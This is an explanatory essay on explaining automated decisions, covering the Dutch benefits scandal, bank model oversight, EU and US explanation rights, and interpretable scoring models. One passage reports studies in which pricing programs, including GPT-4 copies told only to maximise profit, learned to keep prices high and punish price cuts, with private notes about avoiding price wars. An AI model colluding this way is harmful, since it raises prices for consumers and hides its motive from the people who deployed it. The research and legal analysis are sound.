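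One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The government told Amnesty that this did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty rejected that argument, and it does seem wrong, because separating citizens from everyone else sorts people by nationality even if all foreigners are treated alike.

Caseworkers knew that the model had selected an application but were not told why its score was high. They could not tell whether the points came from an odd figure on the form or from the applicant's citizenship. They could only look for errors, and many honest applications contain one. The model was a black box to them because nobody gave them a list of the factors that raised each score, which a model that adds up points could in principle have produced.

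Parents and caregivers had to repay sums that easily reached tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented. By June, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims, and 19,000 had received compensation of at least €30,000. In December, the data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data.

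The model was not responsible for all of this, and Amnesty does not say it was. The 42,000 were victims of the benefits system as a whole, and the government's harsh approach to fraud began in 2011, two years before the model. The table separates the main harms by their source.

| What happened to families | Where it came from | Would reasons for the score have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-citizens got higher risk scores | The model | Yes, caseworkers could have seen the citizenship factor and objected |
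| Payments stopped as soon as the model selected a family | A rule about what selection meant | Slightly, if caseworkers had cleared families faster |
| A missing signature could cost a family all its past benefits | Harsh rules, rigidly applied | No |
| Supposed fraudsters who owed over €3,000 could not pay in instalments | An automatic label of intent or gross negligence | No |
| Parents could not find out what they had done wrong | Officials who refused to say | No |

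Officials also selected people by hand. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The authorities had an incentive to keep investigating because they had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of their new detection methods.

Parents most urgently needed to know which document was missing or which figure looked wrong. A caseworker could have told them that without knowing anything about the score. An explanation of the score would have exposed the citizenship factor sooner, which would mainly have helped people who could challenge the whole system, such as journalists, politicians and the data protection authority. Those people could not get meaningful information about the model either. According to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024),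 the authority warned in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed" and that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms.

### High prices without an agreement

It was at least clear that the bank and the tax authorities owed an explanation. With pricing software, even a complete explanation may not identify anyone who did something wrong.

Many online shops, hotels and petrol stations use software to set their prices. Sellers that agree to keep prices high form a cartel, which is illegal. Sellers can also keep prices high without an agreement, if each expects that a price cut would start a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion and used to think it was hard to sustain without some communication.

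Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would arrive at it by themselves. They simulated a market with two sellers of similar products, each with its own program that chose one of 15 prices in every period. The programs used Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each kept a table with a row for every pair of prices that the two sellers could have charged in the previous period (15 × 15 = 225 rows) and a column for each price it could charge next. Each of the 3,375 entries estimated the long-run profit from choosing that price in that situation. After every period the program updated the entry it had just used:

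new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit this period + δ × best entry in the new row)

Here α sets how fast new results replace old ones, and δ, which was 0.95 in the main experiments, sets how much future profit counts. The new row corresponds to the prices both sellers have just charged. The programs often picked prices at random at first, and did so less over time. They could not send each other messages, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

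Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome on a scale with the same form as the intention quotient for cars:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0 means full competition, and 1 means the sellers earn as much as a perfect cartel. The programs typically reached gains between 0.7 and 0.9. High gains were harder to reach with more sellers, but with four the gain was still above 0.5.

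High prices alone do not prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn how to compete. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in response, and over the next several periods both prices rose back to roughly their earlier levels. The first cut usually lost money for the program that made it. Economists expect the same pattern in a working cartel, where undercutting brings a temporary price war.

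These programs can be inspected in full. An investigator could print the table, find the row for when the rival has just undercut the seller, and see that the highest profit estimate is for a low price. That would fully explain the program's next move. But the table contains only profit estimates, and the seller may have asked the program only for good returns.

It is less certain that the result carries over to real markets. The programs usually needed hundreds of thousands of periods to reach stable behaviour, in a market where demand and costs never changed. In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023), Abada and Lambin argue that some apparent collusion of this kind occurs because programs stop experimenting too early. The best field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark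 and colleagues. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software. The researchers had to infer adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, so the finding is suggestive rather than conclusive.

The objection about slow learning does not apply to language models. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had copies of GPT-4, then a leading model, set prices in a similar simulated market. Each copy received instructions to maximise long-run profit, a history of prices and sales, and its own notes from earlier rounds. The instructions did not mention collusion. Within a few hundred rounds, prices had settled above the competitive level. Small changes in wording affected prices, which were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions included the statement that undercutting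 a competitor usually increases sales.

The program's notes in this experiment included concerns about price wars, and the researchers found that these concerns contributed to the high prices. A competition authority that found similar words in a manager's email would treat them as a clue to motive. But the program wrote these notes for its own later use, and the person who gave it instructions might never have read them.

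This is hard to address under competition law, which mostly prohibits agreements. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American provision, requires a contract, combination or conspiracy, and its European counterpart requires an agreement or a concerted practice. Courts have generally allowed a firm to watch its rivals' prices and respond independently, partly because they could hardly order it to ignore those prices. Investigators therefore look for evidence of contact, such as meetings or messages, but two learning programs installed separately may leave no such evidence.

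Collusion is easier to prove when competitors share a supplier. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to landlords using private data from competing landlords, and it could point to contracts and data transfers. For programs that learn separately, Harrington (2018) proposed a different test in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*. Because authorities cannot find an agreement in the programs' communications, he argued that the law should prohibit certain pricing rules outright. Authorities would look for these rules by feeding a program invented market data and checking whether it punishes price cuts, which resembles replaying a crash with the pedestrian edited out. They could then act without proving intent, but someone would have to decide which responses to a rival are unlawful, and matching a price cut is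 also part of ordinary competition.

### What banks are supposed to know about their models

Bank supervisors try to prevent unexplained decisions through what they call model risk management. A wrong or misused model can cost a bank a great deal of money, so supervisors expect banks to treat models like any other source of risk. Developers document a model's theory, assumptions and limitations. Validators who did not build the model check its design and predictions. Supervisors also expect managers and the staff who use the model to know enough to challenge it.

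All of this assumes that someone understands the model. A validator can compare any model's scores with actual defaults, but unless the model is as readable as the loan rule, the validator can't ask why a missed payment lowers a score by 10 points. Developers of a deep network can document how it was trained, but not the reasoning behind a score.

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, examined how model risk guidelines from five countries would apply to AI. Few of the guidelines mention explainability, but many of their provisions depend on it. The paper notes that banks are told to scrutinise risky models more closely, and that complexity makes a model riskier, so the models banks most need to understand are the hardest to explain. Models bought from a supplier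 are harder still, because the supplier may refuse to reveal how they work. In a British survey cited in the paper, half of the firms said that, for this reason, they only partly understood the AI they used. The United Arab Emirates has the strictest rule on third-party models, forbidding banks to consider one fit for purpose unless they fully understand it.

Lenders seem to have avoided much of the difficulty by keeping their credit models simple. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) reports that scorecards, decision trees and other readable models remain common in regulated credit risk because they are easy to audit, while complex models, including deep networks, are typical of fraud detection, where a bank has to scan huge numbers of payments in real time. This finding comes from a literature review, and nobody seems to have published a good count of the models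 in use. The paper's interviews with 20 finance professionals supported it. Accuracy and compliance were required of any system, and ease of understanding strongly affected whether people adopted it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also find that financial firms are cautious about using AI in critical business, but expect this to change. They mention one bank, Intesa Sanpaolo, that has used machine learning to calculate the capital it must hold against credit risk.

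Simple models do not remove every problem, because the inputs matter too. Evite and colleagues cite research in which digital traces, such as a borrower's email provider, predicted default at least as well as conventional credit scores. If a lender added email provider to a short scorecard, an applicant could follow the whole calculation and still reasonably ask what their email provider has to do with repaying a loan.

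Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest relaxing the demand for explanation in some cases. Supervisors could start by making developers justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than a simpler one. Where its performance is clearly and significantly better, they could allow a bank to use a model that falls somewhat short of the normal standard, with safeguards in place of full understanding:

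- frequent tests of whether the outputs stay consistent when conditions change
- closer human oversight and better control of data
- automatic circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme situations
- readiness to withdraw it quickly if it turns out to have serious flaws

For models that determine a bank's capital, supervisors could restrict the kinds of loan they cover or raise the minimum capital a bank must hold whatever the model's result. The argument for such limits is that banning hard-to-explain models could also deprive banks of better ways to manage risk. This is a good argument about a bank's safety, because errors that cancel out across thousands of loans do little harm. It is weaker for the individual applicant, since a model that testing shows to be stable and accurate on average will still consistently refuse someone whose file contains another customer's missed payment.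 The paper notes that existing guidelines do not explicitly cover what a bank owes to customers affected by its models, and says that they should.

American supervisors have moved towards lighter guidance. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the model risk guidance in place since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) presents the change as tailoring expectations to each bank's size and risks. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise banks for not following it. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, but it should still apply to a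 deep network that only predicts default. The OCC also withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, examiners using the handbook were supposed to check whether banks considered explainability when rating their models.

In November 2026 the OCC followed with a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the agency's new name for AI in general, taken from a recent executive order. The framework covers credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and other uses. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it lets banks classify their systems by possible consequences, autonomy and degree of human oversight rather than by technical sophistication. A bank could therefore put a scorecard and a deep network in the same class if they make the same lending decision.

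Better Markets, a non-profit group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the November framework within weeks. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports the group's criticism that the framework ignores the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason and leaves banks to judge for themselves how AI affects fair lending. The group also complained that the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. In a separate report, it called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models.

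Banks face other checks besides the framework. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers for examining AI in September. A separate law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whatever kind of model they use. But applicants usually cannot test the reason they are given, so its accuracy depends heavily on whether an examiner asks the bank how it was produced.

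## What does the law require a decision maker to explain?

In the United States, a law from the 1970s requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse someone credit. The equivalent right in the European Union comes from data protection law and applies well beyond credit, but lawyers disagreed for years about whether it existed.

### The argument over the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Under Article 22, an organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Article 15 separately lets the person ask for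 "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Goodman and Flaxman (2016) argued in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* that the General Data Protection Regulation would in effect let people ask why an algorithm had decided as it did. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) replied with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*.

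Wachter and colleagues based their case on the regulation's wording. It mentions an explanation of a decision only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble, and a recital can help to interpret a right but cannot create one. Article 22 does not include explanation among the safeguards a person must have. The phrase "logic involved" also appears in Articles 13 and 14, which cover what organisations must disclose when they obtain personal data. There is usually no decision to explain at that point, so the phrase can only mean a general description of the system. Wachter and colleagues thought it had to mean the same in Article 15.

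In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, Selbst and Powles (2017) argued that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, for example to contest a decision. They also doubted that describing a system is separate from explaining its decisions. Describing a simple loan rule does explain its decisions, but a general description of a deep network would not tell an applicant why the bank refused them.

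### When a score counts as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union first had to consider whether a company could avoid explaining a decision by saying that someone else had made it. A German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the credit bureau SCHUFA. The bureau told the applicant the score and outlined its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision and that SCHUFA had only supplied a number.

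The Court rejected this argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party, such as a lender, draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused applicants with low scores. The judges wanted to prevent a gap in protection in which the bank was responsible for the decision but didn't know how the score was calculated, while the bureau knew but had no duty to explain it to the applicant.

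After *SCHUFA*, a credit bureau cannot avoid Article 22 just because a bank employee signs the refusal letter. It is less clear how much an employee must depart from the scores before the bank no longer relies on them strongly, and national courts have to judge that case by case.

### The ten-euro phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the dispute about explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy.

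The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency claimed trade secrecy and lost in court in October 2019, but it gave CK no further information. When she asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city decided that the agency had already told her enough.

The agency had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it had sent her a score that indicated very good credit. But the refusal was apparently based on an assessment with the opposite result.

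CK challenged the city's decision, and the Viennese court hearing the case asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert listed the personal data that went into the score, the formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to hand over other scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, which would have let CK check whether the explanation was true. The Viennese court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law required all this.

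The judges found that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced for them (paragraph 57). They reasoned that the purpose of this right is to let people use their right to contest a decision, which they can't do effectively without knowing the reasons for it. The judges also used Recital 71, which Wachter and colleagues had set aside as non-binding, to help interpret Article 15, which is binding.

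They also said that sending the person a complex mathematical formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible (paragraph 59). A printout of a network's weights would therefore fail, as Sheh and Monteath thought it should. A rule short enough to print on a card might pass, since the objection is to complexity rather than arithmetic. An organisation with a complex system must still give an explanation (paragraph 61).

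The person must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), they must also understand how the system used that data.

The judges suggested that the Viennese court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result (paragraph 62). This is close to a counterfactual explanation. In the loan example, the bank could write that an income of 65 instead of 40 would have secured approval. It could add that without the missed payment the score would have been 45, still 5 points short of approval.

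Both statements are true, and an applicant could act on them. But the bank would choose which variations to mention, and the judgment contains no rule for that choice. Martens and colleagues' example of the undisclosed effect of gender shows how a lender could abuse this discretion.

The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so it has to be faithful in the sense used earlier. If the agency's real assessment of CK differed from the one it sent her, the agency must explain the difference. But this part of the GDPR does not require a justification, so it would not oblige the bank to defend its deduction for a missed payment.

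The Viennese court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify the explanation herself. The Court of Justice did not directly answer this, but pointed out that people have a separate right to check that their personal data are correct. It did not adopt the expert's proposal to disclose a year of other people's scores.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied people access to their data if that access would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exception (paragraph 75). An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see (paragraph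 74).

This partly solves the verification problem, because a judge or official can compare the explanation with the formula even if the applicant cannot. But it works only if somebody brings a dispute and the judge or official has the expertise to make the comparison. With a deep network, the formula alone would not show whether the stated reason was the real one.

It is also slow. The Court of Justice gave its judgment more than five years after an Austrian court had first ruled for CK, and then returned the case to Vienna for a decision. Few people would pursue a refused phone contract for that long. (Whether explanations help those who do contest decisions is a separate matter, discussed later.)

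### A broader right for borrowers

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive goes further for loans. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can ask for human intervention whenever a credit check involves automated processing of personal data. The lender must then explain the assessment clearly and comprehensibly, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

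The GDPR right applies only if a decision is solely automated or someone closely follows a score. Because the directive uses the word "involves", a loan officer who seriously considers the application and uses the score as one factor among several still has to explain the assessment. This removes much of the argument about how strongly a lender relied on a score.

Lenders have had to comply since 20 November 2026 through national laws, because a directive requires governments to legislate and generally does not bind private companies by itself. Borrowers in countries that have not yet passed their law must rely on the GDPR. The directive also excludes mortgages and, with some exceptions, loans above €100,000, although these are the loans whose refusal is likely to matter most to a household.

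### What the AI Act adds

One reason for the legislation, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, is that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. The Act contains two provisions on this, one for the organisations that use AI and one for the people it affects.

The European Commission's *Article 13* sets out the duties of a provider, the company that supplies a system, to a deployer. High-risk systems must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must come with instructions that cover their purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks, and how deployers should oversee them and interpret the logs. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps to explain its output.

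This could help banks that only partly understand the models they buy. But the article does not require an interpretable model, and people can disagree about what "sufficiently transparent" means. Whether current explanation methods meet the standard depends on how reliable they are, which a later section discusses.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives an affected person the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. As with the credit directive, the right applies even if a human made the final decision.

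The list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, includes systems for these purposes:

- assessing creditworthiness
- deciding who gets, keeps or must repay essential public benefits
- pricing life and health insurance
- hiring, promoting, monitoring and dismissing workers
- admitting and grading students
- certain uses in policing, migration and the courts

The credit category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. Evite and colleagues found that banks tend to use their most complex models to detect fraud, so a customer whose payment is blocked by a black-box model may have to rely on the GDPR for an explanation.

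Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. In its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, interprets this to mean that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR right does. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, argues that the new right may have limited practical effect because of the older GDPR right. The credit directive now further reduces the role of Article 86 in most consumer loans. Article 86 should matter more to job applicants and benefit claimants when an official or manager uses a score but does not follow it closely enough to bring the case under Article 22.

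It is unclear how much those people would be told. Under a narrow reading of Article 86, an agency could reply that a risk score prompted an investigation and that the investigator found an undeclared income. The claimant would learn the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not why the score was high. BEUC wants a much fuller answer, including the data used and how they led to the outcome, so that people can recognise a possible breach and complain to a regulator. It has asked for guidelines that would encourage deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked, and require them to give reasons if they refuse a request.

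BEUC argues that the court in *Dun & Bradstreet* interpreted similar words in the GDPR by their purpose, and that judges should treat Article 86 the same way. That seems a reasonable prediction, although the GDPR refers to the "logic involved" and Article 86 does not.

### Why a crash victim gets no explanation

Article 86 excludes one category on the list: safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives road traffic examples such as software that adjusts traffic lights, detects heavy objects on weak bridges or gives some road users priority at junctions. These examples all concern the road system rather than self-driving cars.

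A car's driving software falls outside Article 86 for another reason. The list does not include it, and the Act leaves vehicles largely to the EU's separate approval rules. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to products in this group, and Article 86 is not one of them.

### What the EU postponed

In July 2026 the EU delayed much of the Act, including Article 13. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the main duties for listed high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready.

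The amendment postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it still applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. This is easy to overlook. The law firm Cooley's summary of the changes lists several duties that kept their original dates but does not mention Article 86.

The right in Article 86 is therefore in force, but it may not yet cover any decisions. It applies to decisions based on a high-risk system, and the EU has postponed Section 1, which contains the article that classifies the listed systems as high-risk. A claimant could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the list, which already exists.

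Even if a court accepted that reply, a transitional rule would still exempt some existing systems. If a high-risk system reaches the market before the relevant part of Chapter III applies, the Act binds its operators only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. If the date is December 2027, as it appears to be for listed systems, a bank that uses an existing scoring model would seem to owe no explanation under Article 86 today, and it might owe none in 2028 if the model stayed the same.

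Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030, even if a system's design has not changed. A family in the position of the Dutch parents might have to wait until then for an explanation under the Act.

Article 26, another postponed provision, will require deployers to tell people when a listed system makes or supports a decision about them. Until it applies, many people will not know that such a system was used, so they will not know to ask about it.

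### A proposal to rewrite Article 22

The GDPR could also change, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to begin with the conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of a right not to be subject to them. The proposal would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. These changes would make it easier for lenders to automate decisions lawfully, but people would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the result.

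A less prominent clause may matter more for explanations, by letting organisations refuse access requests they consider abusive because the person has a purpose other than protecting their data. A lender might use it to refuse a request from a rejected borrower who mainly wants the loan. The borrower would have a good reply in *Dun & Bradstreet*, which treats contesting a decision as the main purpose of the right.

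This proposal is in a separate bill from the AI amendments, and the regulation of July 2026 left Article 22 unchanged. Unless the Parliament and Council adopt that separate bill, the current wording and the Court's interpretation of it stand.

### Refusal notices in the United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but credit applicants have long had one. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give its specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires those reasons to be the principal ones. A lender cannot just cite its internal policies or report that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, so the refusal in the loan example could not simply read "25 points, 50 needed".

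The official commentary on Regulation B is more precise than anything in the European texts. The reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it considered, even if the applicant will not see how they relate to repaying a loan. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, though the commentary advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help.

The commentary also suggests that the lender can choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed. For example, those people might start with the 20 points that everybody gets, gain an average of 45 for income, and lose 14 for debt and 1 for missed payments, for a total of 50.

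| Factor | Just-approved average | Refused applicant | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 45 | 40 | 5 |
| Debt | −14 | −15 | 1 |
| Missed payments, with the combined penalty | −1 | −20 | 19 |

Missed payments rank first and income second, so the letter would give these as the reasons. This is a simple form of feature attribution, and it was in the guidance on credit scoring long before deep networks became a concern. It also involves a choice, because the combined penalty depends on both missed payments and debt, but the table assigns all of it to missed payments.

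The notice can still be very brief. The commentary does not require a lender to describe how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so the lender may write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short or how long would have been enough. A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that relies on a credit score from a bureau to disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it.

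The averaging method needs a model that gives each factor its own points. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, published a circular about lenders whose algorithms were too complex for this method. The CFPB concluded that these lenders still had to give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own models was no defence. A lender that could not identify its reasons could not lawfully use the model for the decision. In a 2023 circular, the CFPB warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it did not reflect the real one.

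The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents on unrelated subjects, and lists them in *Withdrawn Guidance*.

The withdrawal did not change the law. The circulars interpreted duties in the Act and Regulation B, neither of which makes an exception for complex models, so a lender that used a black box and guessed at its reasons would still be taking a legal risk. Applicants can sue for their losses and for up to $10,000 in punitive damages. But the agency has withdrawn its public statement that complexity is no excuse, so a lender can now argue more freely that it is.

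### Colorado

Colorado passed a broad law on AI decisions in 2024, then delayed and amended it before it took effect. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), from 1 January 2027 banks must clearly disclose when they use AI in decisions affecting customers. They must also show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes.

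A list of the data used would help an applicant whose file contained somebody else's missed payment, because the applicant could see the error. If the data are correct, the list is much less useful, because a model may use hundreds of items and the list alone would not show which of them mattered. To learn that, a refused borrower in Colorado still needs the federal notice.

The state's Department of Law has since adopted detailed rules. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that they cover automated decisions about existing accounts, including debt collection, and specify when a company may decline a request for human review. The rules could therefore reach borrowers who are struggling to repay a loan, whereas federal refusal notices mostly concern people seeking credit.

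| Law | Trigger | Content owed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A solely automated decision with serious effects, including a score on which a third party relies strongly | On request, the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | 25 May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A consumer credit check involving automated processing | On request, a clear explanation of the assessment, and human review | 20 November 2026, through national laws |
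| AI Act, Article 13 | Supply of a listed high-risk system | Instructions that let the deployer interpret the output | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A harmful decision based on a listed system, except critical infrastructure and road traffic | On request, the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, probably with little effect before December 2027 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Refusal of credit | The specific principal reasons | In force since the 1970s |
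| Colorado's AI law, as it applies to banks | Use of AI in decisions affecting customers | Notice that the bank uses AI; after a denial, all the data used and a way to correct them | 1 January 2027 |

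## Can a system be built so that people can follow it?

The surest way to give a true reason for a decision is to use a model short enough to read. Lenders did this with scorecards long before deep networks, and researchers have since developed more flexible models that people can still read. It is still unclear how much less accurate these models are, and what to do when the input is a photograph or a letter instead of a form.

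### Scorecards, trees and rule lists

A scorecard gives whole-number points for a few facts and adds them up. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints one with five lines that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. Having at least two prior arrests earns a point, for example, and so does being released between the ages of 18 and 24, while being released at 40 or older takes a point off. The card lists the risk for each total, which follows this formula:

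risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for violating a local ordinance, scores 2 points, for a risk of 73%. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0, for a risk of 27%. A program chose the lines and points of this scoring system from data, though it looks like something a doctor or probation officer might have drawn up by hand.

A decision tree asks a series of questions, and each answer determines the next question until the tree reaches a prediction. A rule list is a simpler form that goes through its conditions in order and stops at the first one that holds. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, give this list for predicting arrest within two years:

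1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This list predicts that a 19-year-old man with no record will be arrested and that a 19-year-old woman with no record will not. Many people would object to that, and they can do so because they can read the rule.

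Finding a good short list is harder than reading one. The program behind this list, CORELS, minimises the following quantity:

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS calculates the best result that each unfinished list could lead to, and discards every completion of that list if the result is worse than the best list found so far. It ends with a proof that no other list built from the same candidate conditions does better on the training data. Older programs cannot prove this because they choose one question at a time without going back.

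### Additive models

Scorecards are crude because they treat everyone within a band alike. A generalised additive model replaces the points with a curve for each input:

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a loan is the probability p of default, and b is a starting value. Each f is a curve that converts one input into a contribution to the total. The function g is usually log(p / (1 − p)), which ensures that any total corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1. A reader sees one chart per input and can look up how much each input contributed. Some models add pairwise terms, fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), for inputs that matter in combination, and show them as heat maps.

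The loan rule is a model of this kind, but its output is in points instead of log(p / (1 − p)). Its starting value is 20, and its curves for income, debt and missed payments are straight lines. The extra penalty for combining a missed payment with a debt above 10 is a pairwise term. For the refused applicant, the terms are 40, −15, −10 and −10, which both explain the refusal and make up the calculation that produced it.

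Chen, Lin and colleagues built a more realistic example in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021). One input is an outside estimate of the applicant's creditworthiness, where higher is better. An applicant below 64 gets 1.799 risk points, and one between 71 and 76 gets 0.269. The researchers forced the points to fall or stay level as the estimate improves, so a better estimate can never count against an applicant. They did the same for other inputs where the direction of the effect is clear.

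### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a hospital project of the 1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) tell the story in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. On one dataset a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple additive model with straight lines. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

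A different program, trained on the same records to write rules, learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that was keeping them alive.

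The neural network had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected it for asthma, but they had no way to find out what other patterns of this kind it had learned, so they chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to the problem with an additive model that included pairwise terms, using records of about 14,000 patients. It reached an AUC of 0.858, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest (an average of many decision trees). Its charts again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Doctors could fix such terms by deleting them or redrawing their curves, without retraining the model.

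Testing would not have caught the error. The asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care, so the dangerous rule made the model look more accurate. A doctor who knew that asthma is dangerous exposed the error. A false pattern that agreed with medical opinion could have gone unnoticed in the readable model too.

### Rudin's argument

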